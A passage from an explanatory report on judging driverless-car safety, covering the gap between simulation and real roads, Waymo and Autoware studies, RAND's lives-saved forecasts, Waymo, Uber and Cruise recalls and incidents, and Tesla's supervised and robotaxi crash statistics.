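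Engineers call the difference between simulated and real driving the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of it. According to the review, a simulator can give false confidence by missing failures that would happen on the road, or false alarms by producing failures that would not. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one of four types of measure: sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A more realistic camera image, for instance, does not establish that the car will brake at the same moment in simulation as on the road.

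Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared real and simulated driving directly in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles, and repeated the tests in a full simulation and in two mixtures of real and virtual driving. Driving varied less in the full simulation than in reality, and some failures appeared in one kind of test but not another. Differences in what the sensors detected mattered more than differences in how the car moved. Adding virtual obstacles to the real car's sensor data gave the closest match to real driving. A model car in a laboratory differs greatly from a Waymo taxi, but the engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, also regarded sensors as a weak point. They thought a simulation good enough for testing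 a car's decisions may be unsuitable for testing its perception. If so, the Chandler study is better evidence of what the software would have decided than of what it would have detected.

Simulations also make assumptions about how other people behave. In the Chandler simulations the other driver never braked or swerved, which usually made the software's task harder, since real drivers often do. But there was so little surrounding traffic that a Waymo car that stopped suddenly seldom had anyone close behind to run into it. An earlier company paper, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), warns that such simulations predict what could have happened, but not exactly what would have.

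Scanlon and colleagues used real software, the February 2021 version intended for Waymo's driverless service, and the company said that the same version was then on the road. This makes the study far stronger than an argument about a car that exists only as a specification. But the result applies only to that version on those roads. A company that changes its software may need to test it again, and Waymo's cars now drive in many cities that the study did not cover.

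### A Level 4 system that crashed 1,000 times as often as people

Waymo's software did well in simulation, but another Level 4 system did very badly. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that many researchers use, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), sets out the two-part method.

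The first resembles a driving test, with 14 competencies such as following another car, turning right and responding to a person who crosses the road. The researchers ran every case three times, and a single collision meant failure. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. Among those it failed, it collided in fewer than 3% of runs when turning left across traffic, but in 79% when someone crossed away from a crosswalk.

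In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route with junctions and roundabouts among simulated human drivers. The researchers had adjusted this traffic until its drivers crashed about as often as real ones in Michigan. Crashes at that rate are so rare that a test could take impractically long. The researchers therefore made other vehicles perform dangerous manoeuvres more often and corrected for this afterwards. For example, if cars cut in dangerously 100 times as often as in real traffic, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash.

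After this correction, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles.

Some of Autoware's failures were of a kind that records of human crashes would not contain. At one roundabout, another car edged into its path, and the software planned a new route and then got stuck. Elsewhere it stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because its prediction software, which did not account for traffic lights, predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

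Driverless cars can therefore differ greatly in safety, even when they are all Level 4. Autoware and Waymo's system are both Level 4, but Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often as people in a simulation, while Waymo's system has crashed less often than people on the road. The university's researchers also tested a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software, a Level 2 system, on the real track. It passed all ten cases, which came from two of the competencies that Autoware had failed in simulation. Ten cases are too few to rank the systems, but in these cases the lower level of automation did not mean worse performance.

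The Autoware result is weak evidence about commercial fleets. Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, and the test included no taxi company's software. Citing the 1,000-fold figure against Waymo would be as mistaken as citing Waymo's record in favour of Autoware. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same crash rate in May 2025, and Autoware's developers have since fixed the roundabout fault.

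The simulation was partly idealised too, because the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the exact position of everything around it. Its crashes therefore came from poor decisions rather than poor detection, and it might have done worse with real sensors. But simulated drivers may not make room for a hesitant car as real ones would, so some of the crashes might not have happened on real roads.

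### Forecasting the lives saved

Forecasters face a harder problem than testers because they need a figure for the safety of cars that nobody has built yet. The best-known forecast is "The Enemy of Good" (2017) by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute. They asked whether regulators should allow driverless cars to be sold once they are slightly safer than the average human driver, or wait until they are nearly perfect. The title refers to the mirror error described in the previous section.

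Kalra and Groves compared a policy of allowing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran their model under 500 sets of assumptions. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions over the short term and in all conditions over the long term.

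RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of the scenarios.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
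| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saves about 520,000 more lives because the cars start replacing human drivers 20 years sooner and improve faster, as their software learns from the extra miles.

Both reasons depend on what the user of the model assumes. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the inputs: growth in driving, changes in the safety of ordinary cars, how soon and how widely driverless cars spread, their effect on the demand for travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded. The model calculates how many people would die if the user's assumptions were right, but it does not predict any of these inputs.

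A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on the safety figure:

deaths avoided in a year = *D* × *s* × *a*

Here *D* is the number of deaths a year if people did all the driving, *s* is the share of miles that driverless cars take over, and *a* is their safety advantage. Suppose *D* is 37,000, roughly the American toll in 2016, and *s* is 5%. Cars 10% safer than people (*a* = 0.1) would prevent 185 deaths a year, and cars 10% more dangerous (*a* = −0.1) would cause 185 more. All three policies that Kalra and Groves compared allow only cars already safer than the average driver, so *a* is positive from the first day.

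Their argument against waiting for perfection is good, provided that someone can tell when a car has become 10% safer. RAND conceded in 2017 that there was no accepted way to do so. Kalra also said the best policy probably lies between the two extremes, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said this had not influenced the report.

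Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis in "The Enemy of Good" "deeply speculative" and said there was no consensus on how to compare driverless cars with people (Medical Xpress, 2017). Anyone who cites the analysis as evidence that today's driverless cars save lives commits the benchmarking fallacy, because the cars' safety was an assumption in the model.

A newer forecast takes its safety figure from a real fleet. The surgeons Armaan Malhotra and Avery Nathens and their colleagues assumed either 80% fewer injuries than with human drivers, as Waymo's published data showed, or a more cautious 50% fewer. Byford's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries* gives their results for the United States over ten years. If driverless cars cover 1% of all miles and are 50% safer, they would prevent about 67,000 injuries. If they reach 10% of miles by 2035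 and are 80% safer, they would prevent more than a million. Most of the difference comes from mileage, which is ten times as high in the second scenario, while the safety figure is only 1.6 times as high. Even the second result is within the margin of uncertainty of the researchers' forecast of injuries without driverless cars.

A measured figure is clearly better than a chosen one, but the forecast applies it to cars and roads that Waymo's data do not cover. Malhotra told Howe in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?* that much of the data came from big cities and that researchers would have to extrapolate to rural areas and long stretches of highway. The 80% scenario also assumes that other manufacturers' cars would be as safe as Waymo's.

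## How deployed cars depart from their design

Specifications and many forecasts describe a driverless car that works as its engineers intend. A car on the road can differ from that description. The engineers may have left a situation out of the design, or the software may not do what they designed it to do. The car may meet conditions it was never meant to drive in. An update may change its behaviour, its map may go out of date, and the company may respond badly after a crash.

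Recall notices document many of these failures. An American company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it to NHTSA and explain the remedy. Driverless taxis rarely have to go to a garage for this, because the operator owns the cars and can usually correct the fault with new software. Waymo had issued six recalls by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo filed two more in November.

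### Situations missing from the design

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was meant to detect people and obstacles, predict where they would go, and brake if they were about to cross its path. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. But Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car.

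Uber had also programmed the software to delay hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, to reduce braking for false alarms. During that second the company relied on the human supervisor, who had been looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, changed the software to keep the record of an object's movements when its classification changed, and left the Volvo's braking system on.

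Much of this system worked as Uber had designed it. Engineers who tested it against the same list of situations could have missed the fault because the list was incomplete.

Waymo's cars have had trouble with people who override the usual rules of the road. In November 2026, one came up behind a "traffic break" on a San Francisco freeway. During a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while somebody clears debris or a crash ahead. Hogan was confused by his first one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The Waymo car tried to pass. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

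One of the November recalls concerns officers who direct traffic by hand, whom Waymo's cars are meant to obey. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer and a collision followed. A human driver who loses sight of an officer still knows that the officer is there. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

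### Software that fails at its intended task

Software can also fail in situations that its designers did consider. Waymo's cars are meant to avoid obstacles, but from December 2022 to December 2024 they had 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Nobody was injured. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began investigating in May 2024, and by late December every car had software that made such collisions much less likely. Waymo filed the recall more than four months later, in May 2025.

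Closed freeway lanes have been harder to deal with. In April 2026 Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

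Eight more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that construction crews had closed with cones. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had continued after earlier corrective action. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, and in late November it was still working on a fix.

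The June recall notice described what Waymo's new software was supposed to do, but the autumn incidents showed that the software did not always do it. Reading the notice as proof that Waymo had solved the problem would be a small version of the benchmarking fallacy. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks why Waymo did not issue its earlier quick fixes as recalls from the start, since it eventually acknowledged the faults as safety defects.

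### Floodwater and missing map data

A Level 4 car can stay within its operational design domain only if its software detects unsuitable conditions and responds correctly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove into the water.

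According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to restrict its cars at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Meanwhile, engineers worked on a permanent remedy. The restrictions reduced the danger without making the cars better at handling floodwater. They also changed the miles on which the fleet's crash rate would be measured, since the cars now avoided some of the riskier driving.

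Maps can also cause errors. In May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. The car was meant to stay clear of fixed objects, but its software underestimated the damage the pole could do, and its map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable part of the alley. Waymo recalled its fleet the next month and corrected the software and the map.

Even an accurate map becomes outdated when a crew closes a road. The Phoenix construction zones that Waymo's cars entered in April 2026 were planned, and the remedy for that recall included better identification of such closures. Dirt and wear can also degrade sensors, although neither caused any of the recalls described here.

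### An update that changed how cars treated school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, and stay stopped until it is ready to move. Waymo designed its cars to do this, but also to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These aims can conflict when a bus has stopped to pick up children.

The conflict caused no known problems until Waymo changed another part of the software, which predicts what other road users will do, in a release dated 20 August 2025. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the car out of the way, past a bus that still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

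In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, shortly after it installed the release widely. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, but no collisions.

A week after Waymo finished installing the correction, NHTSA wrote to the company (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were being picked up and dropped off. NHTSA asked whether Waymo would comply and whether it had a suitable software fix. Complying would have narrowed the operational design domain, as the flood restrictions later did.

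Most of the incidents known to NHTSA took place after the correction. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

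The later incidents could have happened even if the original fault had been fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin in January 2026, in which the car stopped for the bus and drove on only after a remote worker wrongly indicated that the bus's signals were inactive. Correcting the software's predictions could not have prevented this incident.

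### Cruise after its crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after certain collisions. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

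Cruise's procedures also failed. Lawyers the company hired to investigate found that its staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not told them about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the next month.

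A deployed system includes the people who review crashes, decide whether to take the fleet off the road and report to regulators. Neither a vehicle specification nor a crash count covers how well they do these jobs. The San Francisco crash counts as one injury crash, although the car worsened the pedestrian's injuries after it had stopped and the company then gave regulators an incomplete account.

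### The same fault in every car

A fault in driverless software can affect every car that runs it, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects one car at a time. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software in both cars wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo updated the software and issued its first recall.

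Shared faults can bunch failures without changing the average number. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the city has one a day on average, and on most days it has no more than two. If instead one rare event makes every car fail at once, the city might have no failures for 999 days and 1,000 on the next. The average is still one a day, but 1,000 simultaneous failures would be much harder for the city to cope with.

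San Francisco had a milder version of this problem during a power cut on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars are meant to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said that they crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing. This procedure was adequate for one car at one dead signal, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that answers came late, and cars stood still in already congested streets. Waymo suspended its service and later gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with less hesitation.

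Shared software also makes faults quicker to correct. Waymo imposed its flood restrictions within a day, while the school-bus correction took 12 days to reach every car and the improved software for gates took seven weeks. Nobody could correct a bad habit in every human driver in a city in that time. But a company can spread a new fault just as fast, because each release in effect replaces every driver in the fleet with a slightly different one. The population of human drivers changes slowly.

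### Harms that crash counts miss

A car can do harm without hitting anything. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars obstructing its crews. Fire department records blamed two stopped Cruise cars for delaying an ambulance that August with a patient who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying the ambulance had room to pass. Even if the fire department was right, the patient's death would not appear in Cruise's crash record. A fair comparison would also need to include the ambulances that human drivers delay, which few cities count.

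Crash records also omit illegal passes of school buses unless somebody is hit. Claims Journal reports 19 such passes by Waymo cars in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Suppose, for illustration, that one illegal pass in 5,000 injures a child. The 25 passes would then cause 0.005 injuries on average, so a crash count would almost certainly show none. But the risk would grow with the fleet, and the first injury could be very serious.

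NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, without waiting for an injury, after a news report about one Waymo car in Atlanta. It reasoned that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had probably had other such incidents.

These violations should be compared with human driving, just as crashes should. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's schools reported thousands of illegal passes in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers. At the stop where the remote worker gave the wrong answer, five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. But human drivers cover far more miles in Austin than Waymo's cars do, so the totals do not show which group is more likely to pass a stopped bus illegally. To work that out, researchers would need to know how many stopped school buses each group encountered. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers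 pass school buses illegally and still decided on the December recall.

### What the failures imply for a fleet's crash rate

Waymo's low crash rate already includes any crashes these failures caused, so the failures do not refute it, and adjusting the rate for them would count them twice. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company reported the crash to the federal government, so it counts towards the fleet's record. The IIHS researchers' favourable result for Waymo also comes from years in which its cars hit gates, a towed pickup and a utility pole. The 16 collisions with gates and chains injured nobody, so they belong in a rate that covers every collision but not in a rate of injury crashes.

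The number of recalls is not a good measure of safety either. A company that monitors its cars closely will find more faults than a careless one. Waymo filed the recall over gates to meet its reporting obligations, after it had replaced the software. Recall counts also can't be used to compare driverless cars with human drivers, who have many faults but are not subject to recalls.

These failures weaken predictions based on a specification. In the formula for the share of crashes prevented, they contribute to *n*, the new crashes that the machine adds. A forecaster who works only from the design will tend to set *n* too low, because the engineers did not intend any of these faults. The failures also weaken forecasts that driverless cars will improve steadily as they gain experience. The August 2025 release made Waymo's cars worse at dealing with school buses, although the company had already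 logged well over 100 million driverless miles.

Updates also make it harder to apply a past crash rate to the future. Suppose that the company in the invented city used a faulty release for 2 million of its fleet's 20 million miles:

| Software | Miles (millions) | Vehicles in injury crashes | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | 2 | 7 | 3.50 |
| All other releases | 18 | 20 | 1.11 |
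| Whole year | 20 | 27 | 1.35 |

The figure for the whole year is correct, and it is still half the residents' rate of 2.7, but none of the software the cars ran had that crash rate. With the faulty release they crashed about 30% more often than the residents, and with the other releases about 60% less often. If the company has corrected the fault without adding another, its current cars are safer than the annual rate suggests, but if the latest release has a new fault, they may be much more dangerous.

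Separating the releases only partly solves the problem, because each has fewer miles and crashes. Seven crashes are too few to show that the faulty release was more dangerous than the residents. A fleet's past record is still good evidence about its next release if the company makes small changes and tests them well. But anyone who relies on that record is also trusting the company's engineering, which the crash rate does not measure directly.

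The same problem arises on new types of road, because the human benchmark behind Waymo's 82% figure excludes freeways. Anyone who applied the figure to freeways in September 2026 would have been guessing, and within two months California had barred the cars from its freeways. The incidents that autumn injured nobody, so they do not show that Waymo's cars crash more often on freeways than people do, and the cars' record on ordinary streets cannot show whether they do.

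## Human supervisors and remote helpers in the machine's record

With a person behind the wheel, a company can collect miles on a road long before its software is ready to drive there alone. The crash record from those miles reflects the combined performance of the person and the software. To a much smaller degree, the same is true of a driverless taxi that can get help from a remote worker.

### The crash rate of a team

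Call a machine error dangerous if it would end in a crash unless somebody stepped in. A supervised car crashes when the human misses such an error. It also crashes when the human causes the trouble, for instance by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment:

team crash rate = rate of dangerous machine errors × share the human fails to catch + rate of crashes the human causes

Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 20,000 miles, and the supervisor catches 99% of such errors and causes no crashes. The other 1% lead to crashes, so the software and supervisor together crash once every 2 million miles. Without the supervisor, every dangerous error becomes a crash, so the car crashes once every 20,000 miles, or 100 times as often.

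Very different machines can have the same supervised record:

| Dangerous errors by the software | Share the human catches | Crashes with a supervisor | Crashes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 20,000 miles | 99% | One per 2 million miles | One per 20,000 miles |
| One per 200,000 miles | 90% | One per 2 million miles | One per 200,000 miles |
| One per 1 million miles | 50% | One per 2 million miles | One per 1 million miles |

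The table also shows that better software may not reduce crashes if the supervisor becomes less attentive. A driver who watches the road because the car needs correcting every day may stop watching once it needs correcting only twice a year. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising is monotonous, which leads to fatigue, and that many drivers trust such systems too much. If the software's errors become ten times rarer but the supervisor goes from missing 1% of them to missing 10%, the team crashes as often as before. If the supervisor misses 20%, the team crashes twice as often.

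A supervised car's safety record can therefore hide an improvement in the software. More often it makes the software look safer than it is, because supervisors make a car less safe only if they cause more crashes than they prevent.

Tesla disputes that its drivers become inattentive. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's Level 2 system. It reports 67% fewer fatigue events with the system on than in manually driven Teslas, and that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds of a warning about the driver's attention. Both figures depend on what Tesla's monitoring detects, and a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else may not trigger a warning. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman considers the monitoring lax enough that the system can stay on when drivers are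 inattentive.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla began posting quarterly crash statistics in October 2018, according to Collision Repair Mag. For years its headline comparison was for Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. In the third quarter of 2024, Tesla compared one crash per 7.08 million miles on Autopilot with one per 670,000 miles nationwide, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*.

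In November 2025 Tesla published separate figures for Full Self-Driving for the first time, divided into major and minor collisions and into highways and other roads. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* reports one major collision per 2.9 million miles with the system on, against one per 505,000 miles for the average driver, Tesla's baseline for roads other than highways. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports an early 2026 update, which lists 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles on all roads in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles.

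A collision generally counts as major if an airbag or another single-use safety device fires. Tesla attributes a collision to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it, whoever was at fault.

Tesla's figure for human drivers is harder to interpret. To get its "U.S. average", Tesla divides the miles driven by all vehicles nationwide by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one car needed towing. The federal data do not separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla splits the national rate in the proportions it finds among its own manually driven cars. It also uses those cars to estimate the national rate of minor collisions. The overall rate of crashes that required towing is therefore the only national crash rate in the comparison that does not depend on data from Teslas.

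It follows that on either type of road,

supervised rate ÷ U.S. average = (supervised rate ÷ manual Tesla rate) × (overall manual Tesla rate ÷ overall U.S. average)

The last factor reflects how much less often manually driven Teslas crash than the average vehicle, perhaps because the cars are newer or their owners more careful. This difference has nothing to do with Full Self-Driving. Koopman's highway figures show its size. Tesla reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving on, 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking, and 1.5 million for the U.S. average. The supervised cars go 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle, but manually driven Teslas already go 3.3 times as far, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the system and its supervisor.

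Tesla itself calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas "the most direct and statistically valid" one, and accepts that its U.S. average may be too high or too low. Its European evidence makes this comparison by road type for 2025:

| Road type | Fewer major collisions than manual Teslas with active safety features | Fewer than older Teslas without them |
|---|---|---|
| Main through roads | 69% | 90% |
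| Urban collector roads | 50% | 74% |
| Local streets | 40% | 71% |

Comparison with the older cars makes the system look better on every type of road. Even the middle column may exaggerate the system's benefit, because drivers choose when to use it. Tesla says it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that its results are associations rather than estimates of cause. If a driver switches the system off before an awkward junction, the risk of that junction moves into the manual record, and so does a crash there six seconds later.

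Koopman objects to this five-second limit, since the federal reporting rule looks back 30 seconds. He also points out that Tesla's figure for human drivers includes crashes in which a car was towed but its airbags did not deploy, while Tesla leaves such crashes out of its own count. Some of the worst crashes destroy the equipment that would have reported them to Tesla. Tesla gives no figures for deaths, although it has to report them to the government. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in the federal reports for July 2026, four of them fatal. These numbers do not give a rate without the matching mileage.

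Koopman concludes that Tesla's November 2025 report shows nothing useful about the system's safety. His criticisms most weaken the comparison with the U.S. average. They weaken the comparison with manually driven Teslas less, although drivers' choices about when to use the system could explain a 40% difference more easily than a 69% difference.

Even a perfect comparison would describe the combined performance of the software and its human supervisor. In *Article 39*, Tesla attributes the low collision rates partly to drivers' ability to take over, and describes technology meant to "augment, rather than replace, human oversight". If the two together have a major collision every 5.3 million miles, the software alone might have one every 53,000 miles if drivers catch 99% of its dangerous errors, or every 2.65 million miles if they catch half. Anyone who cites Tesla's figures as evidence about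 a Tesla with nobody at the wheel is assuming that the supervisor made no difference.

### Tesla's robotaxis with and without a monitor

Tesla's taxis provide more direct evidence. They started in Austin in mid-2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat, and Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), its rides in the San Francisco Bay Area use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), so they are no better evidence about driverless cars than the owners' miles.

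The most recent breakdown is in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla. It counted 43 robotaxi crashes in federal reports from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. No matching mileage is available for all 19, but Fortune (2026) reports 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, before the monitors began to leave.

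| | With a monitor, to mid-January 2026 | Without a monitor, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | About 800,000 (estimated) | Nearly 2 million |
| Miles per crash | About 57,000 | About 83,000 |

The cars without monitors have the better record, though the worked example might suggest the opposite. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Tesla also chose when and where to remove the monitors, and its software changed in the meantime, so the two columns differ in more than whether a monitor was present.

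The driverless figures suggest that robotaxi crashes grew more slowly than miles, although Motorhead says they grew faster. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles on 22 July. Motorhead's monthly counts give six to nine driverless crashes by then, or one every 42,000 to 63,000 miles. Over the next ten weeks the cars had 15 to 18 more in about 1.6 million miles, or one every 90,000 to 108,000. Crashes became more frequent because the fleet was driving much more. Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" is no more informative than Motorhead's claim, since it depends on what the company considers notable.

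Several writers have compared the monitored cars' record with that of human drivers. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) finds a crash rate four times as high as Tesla's own figure for human drivers' minor collisions, and nearly nine times as high as a federal figure of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. It warns that the comparison is imperfect. The larger multiple also repeats the unit error described at the start by counting human crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Using the national figure of one crashed vehicle per 300,000 miles reduces the multiple to about five.

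That is still not a fair multiple, because Tesla has to report bumps that most people would never report to the police. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes a collision with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour and a pothole hit at 5 miles per hour. But one low-speed crash in Austin sent somebody to hospital with a minor injury. The headline's eight crashes also combine two records, since four of the cars were driverless and four had human supervisors.

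### Test miles and takeovers

Test drivers are better at supervising than most car owners, so their miles are even weaker evidence of how the software would do alone. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, notes that earlier studies that used equivalent definitions of a crash found lower crash rates for test cars in California than for the public. But the test drivers made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in 3.67 million miles between 2014 and 2018, or one every 23 miles. They were trained to anticipate collisions and unexpected behaviour by the car, and Goodall doubts that their crash rates would apply to ordinary drivers.

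Engineers call a takeover a disengagement. Nobody knows how many disengagements prevented a crash, so counting them does not reliably measure what the car would have done alone. If one in 1,000 prevented a crash, the California cars would have had about 160 more crashes without their drivers, or 44 per million miles. If one in 100,000 did, they would have had fewer than two more, or about 0.4 per million miles. The national human rate of 3.3 lies between these two figures, so the same number of takeovers could come from cars that are far worse than human drivers or far better.

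The number of disengagements also depends on the company's instructions. A cautious company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will record more of them than a reckless company with the same software. Companies can simulate what would have happened without the takeover, though these simulations have the usual limits.

A clean test record can also mean little simply because the test covered too few miles. Tesla's European evidence includes more than 793,000 supervised miles by its engineering fleet with no collisions due to the system's performance. At the North American rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, the expected number over that distance is 0.15, so a fleet no better than the customers' cars would probably have had none either.

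Robert (2019) asked in *Are Automated Vehicles Safer than Manually Driven Cars?* whether the record of automated vehicles should include systems that need a driver. He expected that including them would almost certainly improve the record. The IIHS researchers excluded them. They found 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo vehicles, but calculated their crash rate from only the 64 that occurred in driverless operation and from driverless miles. Waymo's published comparison also uses only driverless crashes and miles, so no one in the car could have caught the software's errors.

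### What remote helpers do

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person outside the car advises the system, from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. A remotely driven car has a human driver, even though the driver's seat is empty.

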